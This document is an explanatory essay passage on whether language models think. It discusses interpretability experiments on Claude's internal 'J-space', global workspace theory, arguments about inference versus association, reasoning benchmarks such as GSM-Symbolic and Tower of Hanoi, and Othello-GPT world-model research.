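People do many things without thinking about them, and some of a model's work also seems to bypass the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that appeared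 in the middle. Over eight passages, the swap changed the answers to both kinds of question in essentially every trial, but had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting the French sentence.

In that experiment, the word "Spanish" was active in the J-space during all the tasks, whether or not the model used it. By contrast, the lens showed no numbers while the model was tracking the length of a line of text, which it needs to do to break lines in the right place. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

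The researchers also suppressed the J-space more generally by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position in a band of layers, sparing those for words the model was already likely to write next. The model still wrote fluently, and its predictions changed little at most positions in ordinary text. Under the heaviest suppression, it performed about as well as before at judging sentiment and grammar, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice exam questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and answering trivia questions.

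Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between flexible and automatic processing. But trivia questions need little reasoning, and some exam questions need a lot. In most of the tasks where performance held up, the model only had to classify something, pick an option or copy a phrase, while in the tasks where performance dropped, it had to produce the content itself. The suppression may therefore partly damage the model's ability to produce content, as well as its ability to reason. The more precise swaps are better evidence about reasoning because they produce a specific different answer, not just a worse one.

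Suppressing the J-space hurt performance on GSM8K's word problems less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written steps seem to partly substitute for the J-space. This fits the earlier finding that models depend on their text mainly when a problem needs more steps than they can do silently.

### Comparison with a workspace in the brain

The design of these experiments follows global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain conscious access. On this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace and the brain broadcasts it to all these systems, so that a person can talk about it, remember it and reason with it.

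The J-space is small and widely connected, like such a workspace. In the middle layers, the next layer's artificial neurons amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. The question of thought depends on whether information is available for many purposes at once.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory's account of the brain. They think being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter the workspace, so a machine could be conscious too. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they find many parallels. They think the J-space makes information globally available, and they see early signs that the model also monitors itself.

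Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences between brains and transformers. Loops between brain areas keep a thought active, and the brain stays active without any input. A single run of a transformer has no such loop, and it doesn't start until there is text to process. They think this difference may matter less than it first seems, because later layers build on earlier ones and the model rereads its own text. Claude also has no body, and a conversation doesn't change its weights.

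They proposed further tests, and their exchanges with the Anthropic team led to several new experiments. In people, a faint stimulus at the threshold of awareness tends to be either clearly present in the workspace or absent from it, an effect called ignition. The Anthropic team imitated this by giving the model a blend of two country names. In the early layers, the model's internal state followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it usually settled near one country or the other.

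Capacity was another concern, because the J-space can hold about 25 active words, while most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items. But many of those words are variations on one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Another test is based on conditioning experiments, in which people generally have to be aware of a signal to link it to an event that comes after a gap. In the version for Claude, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made it harder for the model to predict "river" when the gap between the two words was longer, but not when they were adjacent.

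A further test is whether a model can deliberately avoid an obvious answer. The model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the France vector from the J-space's lower layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. The model apparently needs the representation in those layers to hold the answer back. Dehaene and Naccache also suggested testing whether a model can learn the overall pattern of a sequence when that conflicts with what usually comes next, and whether it represents how confident it is.

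Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study possible consciousness in AI are more cautious in their response to the paper. They accept that some of the model's representations are available for reasoning and report, but distinguish this from two stronger claims: that these representations form a unified stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next, and that this stream serves a set of specialised modules, as global workspace theory requires. The J-lens selects directions by their influence on what the model says, so it is less surprising that they are influential in general. The representations for arithmetic and for creative writing, for example, might work by separate mechanisms. Butlin and colleagues see signs of a unified stream, but don't think the paper establishes one.

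Reasoning requires earlier steps to influence later ones, and the swaps show that this happens in at least some tasks. It doesn't require every feature that global workspace theory describes. A system could work out 21, then 42, then 49 without the brain's specialised modules.

### Holding and reporting a thought

People can usually think about oranges while copying out a sentence. The researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". It copied the sentence correctly, and the lens showed "orange" partway through. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In a related test, when a calculation was the model's only extra task, the result was among the lens's top five words in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to concentrate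 on another concept.

Some of this isn't control, because just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials. Instructing the model to concentrate on the concept added only a little, and telling it not to think about the concept had almost no effect, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. But describing the concept as irrelevant to the task made it much less likely to appear, which is better evidence that instructions can influence what the model represents.

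A model can also represent something as a supposition. When the researchers told it to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" became much more active in the J-space. But a probe that detects Python code from the rest of the model's state hardly responded, though it responded strongly to actual Python. The model's state therefore differed between imagining Python and reading it, which is relevant to whether models can have beliefs.

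To test the model's reports, the researchers asked it to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", that word ranked high on the lens's list. When they replaced soccer with rugby inside the model, it answered "Rugby". The lens picks out states that affect what the model says, so some link between the lens and the answer is guaranteed. A stricter test again split each concept into its J-space part and the remainder, then gave both the same strength. Swapping the J-space part brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

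Those reports concern things the model was asked to think of. Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, had earlier tested whether models notice a thought they weren't asked to have, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To inject a thought, Lindsey recorded a model's internal state when it was asked about a concept, subtracted its average state for other concepts, and added the resulting vector to the model's state in an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that a thought might have been injected, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and identified the injected thought in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice an injected thought.

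The lack of false alarms suggests that the correct reports weren't guesses. But the model failed to report the injected thought about four times out of five, so a missing report is only weak evidence that there was no thought. An injected vector is also an unusual disturbance, so detecting one doesn't show that the model can monitor its ordinary states.

Gurnee and colleagues adapted this experiment to find out where the reports come from. They began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to say which one. When they injected "lightning" while the model read the question, it named lightning but didn't mention it earlier in its answer. In one version, the model named the injected concept 54% of the time. This fell to 9% after they disabled the 1% of attention units that best relay J-space contents from one token to later ones. Disabling the same number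 of randomly chosen units didn't lower the rate. These figures aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because the model no longer had to decide whether there was a thought.

Models are worse at reporting how they reached an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it had reached 95 a different way. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the stories people invent about their own mental processes. The shoppers who chose stockings by position could say which pair they preferred, but not why. Likewise, a model may be able to report an intermediate result, such as "spider", but not the process that produced it.

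A model's reports of its own experience need even more caution. When asked to describe its stream of consciousness, Claude normally writes about thinking and feeling. With part of the J-space suppressed, its account became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of what people were feeling in imagined scenes. The J-space therefore seems to help the model write about experience in general, whether or not the model has any.

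### What a list of words leaves out

The lens has one vector for each token, so it can't directly represent a concept that takes several tokens to name. For instance, it picks up "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solve this by building a vector for a whole word from passages in which that word would come next. When they used this method to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German.

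A more serious limitation is that the lens lists words without the relations between them. If it showed "Louise", "Abdel" and "called", nobody could tell who had called whom. The case for a language of thought rested partly on the ability to tell the thought that Louise called Abdel from the thought that Abdel called Louise, and to get from one to the other. The model may well represent the relation somewhere that the lens doesn't show. The list is also only approximate, because at some positions the words make no sense, and nobody knows whether the lowest layers contain concepts that the lens misses.

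The number of layers also limits how many steps like 21, 42 and 49 can follow one another silently.

Within these limits, the swaps provide the kind of evidence functionalists ask for. A description of a spider produces the state for "spider", which leads the model to give the right number of legs, and a state for "France" contributes to several answers. Unlike anything in Block's lookup table, both states play part of the causal role of a thought, even though the model writes neither the steps nor an explanation.

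It is harder to say what these states are about, since the lens identifies each state by a word that the state makes more likely. "Spider" could stand for the animal or just prepare the model to write "spider". One experiment counts somewhat against the second reading. The model answers with the Chinese word for "big" when asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", but the lens also shows the English word. When the researchers swapped the English "big" for "long", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The state therefore does more than prepare the model to write a particular English word. But Nanda points out that the vectors for a word and its translation may be similar, so the swap could have changed the Chinese word directly. Even if English and Chinese share a concept, that concept might only link words to each other.

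## Do a model's steps follow from reasons or from association?

Someone who sees a wet road and concludes that it rained has made an inference, because the first thought supports the second. Thinking of pepper on hearing "salt" is only an association, because the two words often occur together but salt is no reason to believe anything about pepper. When a language model goes from webs to "spider" to "8", one state leads to the next, but each step could be an inference or an association.

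### The argument from rationality

In *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that ChatGPT makes no inferences because it doesn't think at all:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, since nothing can be both rational and not rational. They call a thinker "rational" if its inferences are mostly correct, meaning that what it already believes entails or supports what it concludes.

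They defend premise 1 as generally true of thinkers, and they accept the psychological evidence that people often reason badly. But they say that if something never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to assume that it isn't a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one.

Premise 2 depends on what a model's evidence is about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that ChatGPT's premises could only concern statistical patterns among words. Suppose ChatGPT starts from the fact that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is" and concludes that Paris is the capital of France. On their view, this confuses a word with the thing it names, like concluding that the city of Paris has five letters because its name does, and ChatGPT would make this mistake constantly. They allow that its conclusions might also be about words, in which case its inferences could be correct.

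Given that concession, premise 2 would be false, because a system that mostly makes correct inferences about words is rational by their own definition. They could then conclude at most that ChatGPT doesn't think about the world.

Inferring facts about the world from what people write or say isn't always a mistake, either. Most people who know the capital of Mongolia have only read or heard it, and agreement among many writers is good evidence. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that a human reader knows the sentences describe a country, while ChatGPT may not. That dispute is about what a model's states represent, and Goldstein and Levinstein think that learning to predict words can favour states that represent the world. Some reasoning barely depends on how the dispute is settled. In the apple problem, the premises are in the question, and 3 follows from 23 − 20 whatever the numbers count.

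### Are bad inferences inferences?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject premise 1. They point out that "not rational" can mean irrational, like someone who reasons badly, or arational, like a rock. A system is irrational only if it makes incorrect inferences. Making inferences, even incorrect ones, is thinking, so an irrational system thinks.

They argue that this holds on very different theories of inference. On Paul Boghossian's theory, a thinker who infers must *take* the premises to support the conclusion, and can be wrong about that, just as someone can see a straight stick as bent.

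Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require a formal rule, built into the system's architecture, that applies because of a thought's structure, regardless of its content. For example, the rule might lead from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G". A system could also have a bad rule, such as one that leads from "X is G" back to "X is F".

Cameron Buckner sets a lower standard for inference, which animals can meet by judging similarity flexibly. He describes lions that normally leave giraffes alone but have learned to attack ones stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lion that misjudges the depth of the sand may get kicked, but it has still made an inference.

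This shows that a thinker can get any particular inference wrong, but Stoljar and Zhang were asking about something that gets every inference wrong. The pupil's bad line looks like a failed inference rather than scribble partly because the teacher has presumably seen the pupil reason well before. If a system never inferred correctly, we would need another reason to call its steps inferences, such as a faulty rule found inside it. The reply therefore works best for people who think a system's inner workings can show that it is inferring. It matters less for current models, which get many things right.

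(*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) proposes replacing the word "reasoning" with "inference", but in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample. A program that predicts house prices also does that, so the change of word doesn't answer the philosophers' question.)

### Thinking only by association

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think, they probably think only by association. They assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states about the world. They count association as thinking because people say "that made me think of lawyers" when the word "unscrupulous" brings lawyers to mind.

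Their test relies on the fact that associations don't respond to reasons. Mandelbaum's example is a person who eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. The smell will go on making them feel sick even after they learn that someone had poisoned the fish. What does weaken an association is extinction, in which one thing keeps occurring without the other. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will stop if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Counterconditioning also works, by attaching an opposite value to the association, such as a punishment. The test is then:

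If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change the step from M₁ to M₂, and reasons can't, the step is probably associative.

The word "directly" rules out things like brain damage, which can disrupt any kind of step. Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to four ways of changing what a model does.

| Way of changing the model | Example | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" trains on Wikipedia and stops putting "furiously" after "sleep" | Extinction |
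| Fine-tuning on human ratings | Raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question" until the model stops writing it | Counterconditioning |
| Changing a setting, such as how randomly a program picks tokens | The model answers "Where is Paris?" in more varied ways | Not direct, like an electrode in the brain |
| Chatting | A user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a change by reasons |

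The verdicts on training plausibly describe the training, but they don't establish what kind of step it produces. The same training first led the modular-addition network to memorise answers and later to calculate them. Children learn long division by doing exercises and having them marked, and nobody concludes that they divide by association. The test allows for this, because a step counts as associative only if reasons *can't* change it. The thesis therefore depends on the verdict about chatting.

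### Can a user give a model a reason?

Gottlieb and colleagues agree that chatting is the difficult case. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then gives 4, a model can answer 9, apparently because it has found the rule y = 2x + 1. They grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning.

They argue that a consideration can change someone's mind in the relevant way only if it becomes that person's own reason, which requires the person to believe it. If a model has lasting beliefs, they are presumably in its weights. Chatting with a model doesn't change its weights, so it can't come to believe what the user tells it, and the user's remark can't be its reason for anything.

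They also consider whether a remark could work by redirecting the model's attention. But they use the philosopher Susanna Siegel's account, on which attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. So applying this account would require already knowing whether the model makes inferences.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a new belief requires new weights. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and a model could make such a judgement in its temporary activity. A person with severe amnesia can follow an argument, change their mind for a reason, and forget it ten minutes later. Swapping France for China in Claude's internal activity also changed several answers without changing any weights.

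The user's remark stays in the text that the model reads at every later step, so it can affect the rest of the conversation much as a stored belief would. It has changed what this running instance of the model will say, but the model learns nothing lasting from the chat and may make the same mistake with the next user. It therefore matters here whether the thinker is the model or one running instance of it, although Gottlieb and colleagues hope that the choice makes no difference.

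### Withdrawing a claim after a counterexample

Suppose a model claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, because it has tried 0, 1, 2 and 3 and got 41, 43, 47 and 53. A user suggests trying 40. The model works out that

40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41

and withdraws the claim.

The frozen weights are not the main reason to doubt that this is a response to reasons. A bigger worry is that the model would have backed down whatever the user said. Training on people's ratings could link objections with apologies, and that link would be an association. One can find out by changing the user's message:

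- The user says, just as confidently, that 39 is a counterexample. It isn't, since it gives the prime 1,601, so the model should check and disagree.
- The user asks whether the claim holds for every n below 40. It does, so the model should accept the narrower version.
- The user asks for other failures. All three terms are divisible by 41 when n is 41 or 82, so the model should be able to find those.

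This formula is famous, so a real test would need less familiar ones. But if a model gave the right response each time, its answers would depend on what the evidence supports and not just on whether someone objected. That seems to be all that responding to a reason within a conversation involves. If the model withdrew its original claim as readily over 39 as over 40, the withdrawal would be no evidence of inference, however sensible its explanation sounded.

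Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe a related psychology experiment in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what that person thinks is inside. In 2023, Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 solved the original but often failed the altered version, as if it were still following the familiar story. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors went away when the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag implies. One would expect this if the models had been drawing inferences but lacked that premise. But the added words also pointed towards the right answer, so association could explain some of the improvement.

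### Rules with blanks

A model could pass the counterexample test and still not meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition, which requires steps that follow from structure. To use the rule "if X is F, then X is G", a system must be able to fill in X with anything and keep track of what it put there, which is called variable binding. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers don't do this, and other evidence that their ability to recombine familiar parts is limited.

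There is also evidence that transformers can learn to follow a chain of steps. In 2025, Wu, Geiger and Millière trained one on short programs with lines such as "a = 7", "b = a" and "c = b", mixed with irrelevant ones, and tested whether it could give the value of a variable. Early in training it guessed. Then it learned a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and eventually it learned to follow chains of up to four steps. The researchers altered its internal activity and found that it used the tokens' vectors as a kind of memory, with certain attention units moving values between them. It developed this mechanism in training, without anyone designing it. But the network was trained only on this task, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot solves word problems the same way.

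### Changing the numbers and adding kiwis

A word problem also has blanks, since the same method works for any names and suitable numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in each one 50 times to make 50 versions of the test. The 25 models they tested scored differently from version to version, and mostly lower than on the original questions. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%. The researchers concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

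The variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each version has only 100 questions. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, its score will typically vary by about

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points, through luck alone. GPT-4o's scores varied by 1.9 points around an average of 94.9%, almost the same as its 95% on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that under a different statistical test, which their critics prefer, the drops from the original questions are not significant.

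Irrelevant information had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Accuracy with new names and numbers | Accuracy with an irrelevant clause added |
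|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

For some models, it didn't even help to put eight worked versions of the same question, without the distracting clause, in the prompt.

Subtracting the small kiwis could come from an association between a certain kind of phrase and subtraction, or from a bad inference. A pupil might subtract them, for example, after reasoning that the question wouldn't mention them unless they mattered. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with what one would expect of a schoolchild, but give no scores for actual children. A more informative test would be to tell the model that small kiwis still count, then see whether it also counts bruised apples in the next question.

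These models all date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest, o1-preview, lost the least accuracy, and it still scored 94.0% when the researchers made the questions harder by adding two relevant clauses.

### Puzzles that need hundreds of moves

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), who included several of the same Apple researchers, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on this and three other puzzles. Accuracy fell to about zero once the puzzles were large enough. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for solving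 the puzzle hardly helped.

Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed at a puzzle about actors and their agents crossing a river, which needs only 11 moves for three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the river puzzle is rarer on the web. If so, familiarity mattered more than the number of steps, which is consistent with the models relying on learned patterns.

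In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the larger river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three. Writing out every move for a large tower could also exceed a model's output limit, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though there were only a few trials. Their success is weak evidence of reasoning, since such programs are common in training text. Lawsen also noted that a model that gets each token right with probability 0.9999 has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error.

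Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the tallest towers. They pointed out that with 8 disks the first mistake came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before any output limit. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always picked the most likely token, which removes the randomness.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) partly supported both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed the Tower of Hanoi from about 8 disks when it had to give only a few moves at a time, so output length wasn't the whole problem. But it solved the three-pair river puzzle that Claude had failed, and a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

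*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) argues that long runs become unreliable even when a task requires no search, because small uncertainties accumulate. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this more directly by giving models the best strategy and having them make each move in a separate run. In the Tower of Hanoi, every move had a low error rate. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to swap places, models almost always got most moves right, but they got a few wrong more than half the time. Different models mostly failed at different moves.

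A system that applied one rule in every position shouldn't keep failing at the same few, so this pattern suggests that models also rely on what they have learned about particular positions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could reply that a system can have a rule and still often misapply it. Pushkin and Abbé's next experiment also counts against pure association. When the models' separate attempts at a move disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had them plan eight moves ahead and compared the overlapping plans. With 15 pieces on each side, which takes 255 moves, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 0% to 100%. With 17 on each side, which takes 323 moves, it was 80%. The 2025 models had collapsed on versions that needed about 24 moves.

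GPT-5.2 had the strategy in its prompt, and a separate program divided up the work, so the experiment tested the model's ability to carry out a plan, not to find one. Pushkin and Abbé think looking ahead helps because a wrong move leads to contradictions that the model can detect and correct. If they are right, the model rejects a move because of what follows from it, which is a way of responding to reasons.

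Models have also done well on problems where nobody gives them a strategy. Keller and Eisenmann note that models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. One can still call every step in such a solution an association, but these associations would have to keep track of what the proof has assumed and abandon any line of argument that leads to a contradiction, which the association between salt and pepper can't do. Buckner could easily accept this, since he sees inference as a refined form of association. A sharp distinction between inference and association would need a better test than whether a conversation changes the model's weights.

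## Does competence in one narrow domain, or in language alone, count as thought?

A system might draw good inferences about one subject and fail at everything else. In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that such failures would distinguish machines from people. A machine might do some things as well as people, or better, but he thought it would fail at others because it needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, while reason is a "universal instrument". On this view, a machine's success in a small domain shows only that it has the right parts for that domain.

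### From a calculator to a person

Many systems fall between an adding machine and a person, and they differ in several ways. In this table, a system represents something if it has an inner state that tracks that thing and affects what the system does.

| System | What it represents | What it can use this for | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The numbers typed in | A fixed set of operations | None |
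| Chess engine | Positions, including ones not yet on the board | Choosing chess moves | Winning, which its designers chose |
| Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves | The board | Predicting legal moves | None within the game |
| Language model | Much of what a text describes | Many tasks, including new ones explained in the prompt | Mostly the user's |
| Person | The world they see and act in | Almost anything, including tasks they meet years later | Many, some lasting for decades |

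Unlike a calculator, a chess engine compares alternatives, working out what would follow from each move and choosing accordingly. In most engines, programmers wrote the search procedure that does this, but training can produce something similar. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, that the network in the engine Leela Chess Zero represents the best moves later in a line of play, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. But the engine can't use what it represents to explain the game to a beginner, or to play draughts.

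The systems in these rows can't be ranked on a single scale. Othello-GPT learned to represent a board from indirect evidence, which no calculator does. But it learned from random games and doesn't play to win, so a chess engine is closer to having a goal.

A system can also use what it has learned without being able to learn something new. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so they give the same answer to every question about the map. Both then receive a full list of the connections in a different network. One draws a new map, and the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the first network could not have revealed this difference. Wu also distinguishes between learning a rule from a description, learning it from examples, choosing which examples to look at, and remembering the rule afterwards.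 A system can do some of these without the others.

Descartes's test mainly measures learning and transfer. A machine that fails it can't take up new subjects, but it might still be reasoning about the subject it already handles.

### What Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

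In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of tokens such as "E3", one for each of the 60 squares where players can move, and was not given the rules or a board. After training, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This copy's error rate was 0.02%.

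Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a system keeps track of a board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the position, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time.

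The probes that read the board from the network's activity with a 1.7% error rate might have computed the board themselves. But the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, which makes this less likely. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums and so can compute little themselves, never got below a 20% error rate, even on the trained network.

The earlier linear probes were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the labels swap after every move. Linear probes that used these labels were up to 99.6% accurate. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models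 of different designs learned similar board features when trained on Othello.

The linear labels also make the board easy to edit. If x is the network's state and p is the direction that stands for "mine" on a certain square, the new state is

x′ = x + αp

where α sets the size of the change. Nanda and colleagues made this edit at every layer, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, they counted an average of 2.72 errors per position, including both illegal moves and missed legal ones. With it, they counted 0.10. Li and colleagues had used a more complicated edit and reduced the errors from 2.68 to 0.12, or from 2.59 to 0.06 in positions that no legal game can reach.

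### One board or many local rules?

Othello-GPT must work out the board position differently from a person, who would replay the moves in order. A game can last 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers, too few to replay a long game move by move in a single run.

Researchers who examined the network's inner workings in 2024 found that it seems to use a large number of local rules. One neuron, for example, responds when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule doesn't apply to other parts of the board, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it. Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Single neurons in three of the layers detected about three-quarters of the 1,036 such patterns almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that the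 network has only a collection of separate rules, although they couldn't exclude a general procedure.

This resembles Descartes's machine, which has a separate part for each action. But a network can use local rules and still represent the board, since some of the rules work out the board and others use it to find moves. The more useful questions are whether the rules' results fit together into a single representation of the board, and whether the network can use that representation for anything besides finding moves.

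Vafa and colleagues tested the first of these. If two openings lead to the same position, a network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. They also replaced some of the network's moves with other legal moves to see whether it could continue the game. They compared the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games with one trained on a much smaller set of championship games.

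| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| First choice is illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Same position, same continuations (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Game stays legal when 10% of moves are replaced | 97% | 5% |

The championship network usually picks a legal move, but it doesn't represent the board consistently. The two networks have the same design, so the difference must come from their training games.

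Even the better network takes shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its whole internal board becomes correct. Editing that board still changes its moves at that stage of the game, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58.

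The evidence that such a network can use the board for other tasks is weaker. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained several new networks on Othello and then gave them small tasks that depended only on the position. In one, they randomly labeled each position 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different games that led to the same position. Learning Othello did not help. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer that had learned the game scored 0.70, and one that had never seen it scored 0.71. At telling different positions apart, the first scored 0.62 and the second 0.84. When the researchers trained a network to write out the board, it often got squares wrong, but it recovered "enough of" the board that the legal moves in its version were frequently correct.

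The same study trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did almost perfectly. After further training to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's.

But *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks that learned several versions of Othello with different rules and used a shared representation of the board for all of them. A small separate feature determined which rules applied.

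Othello-GPT's internal state for a disc therefore plays part of the role of a belief that the disc is there, since it guides the network's moves even in positions that were not in its training data. A person with that belief could also count the discs or say who was ahead. The dispute over "world models" is partly about how many of these abilities the term requires. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) allows that a network can have a real world model that explains only part of what it does.

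### All or nothing, or kinds and degrees?

Donald Davidson gave a good argument that thought is all or nothing. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he asks whether a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak believes that the cat went up that tree. He argues that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many others, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. No single one of these is essential, but without a good number of them there is no reason to say that the belief is about a *tree*. He concludes that beliefs come in large networks or not at all, and argues further that only creatures with language have them.

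By this standard, Othello-GPT has no beliefs about discs, because it has no other information about them. The argument is much weaker against language models, which can answer many questions about trees.

The case that thought comes in kinds and degrees starts with how people acquire such a network of beliefs. Children pick up beliefs about trees over years, and there is no single day on which they start to think. Davidson conceded that we lack a good vocabulary for the stages between not thinking and thinking. People can also lose one ability and keep another, as when someone loses most of their language but can still do arithmetic.

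Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, criticises academic publishers for treating thinking as a single thing in policies that say language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin would ask which creative or critical tasks the publishers mean, and how reliably a given system does them.

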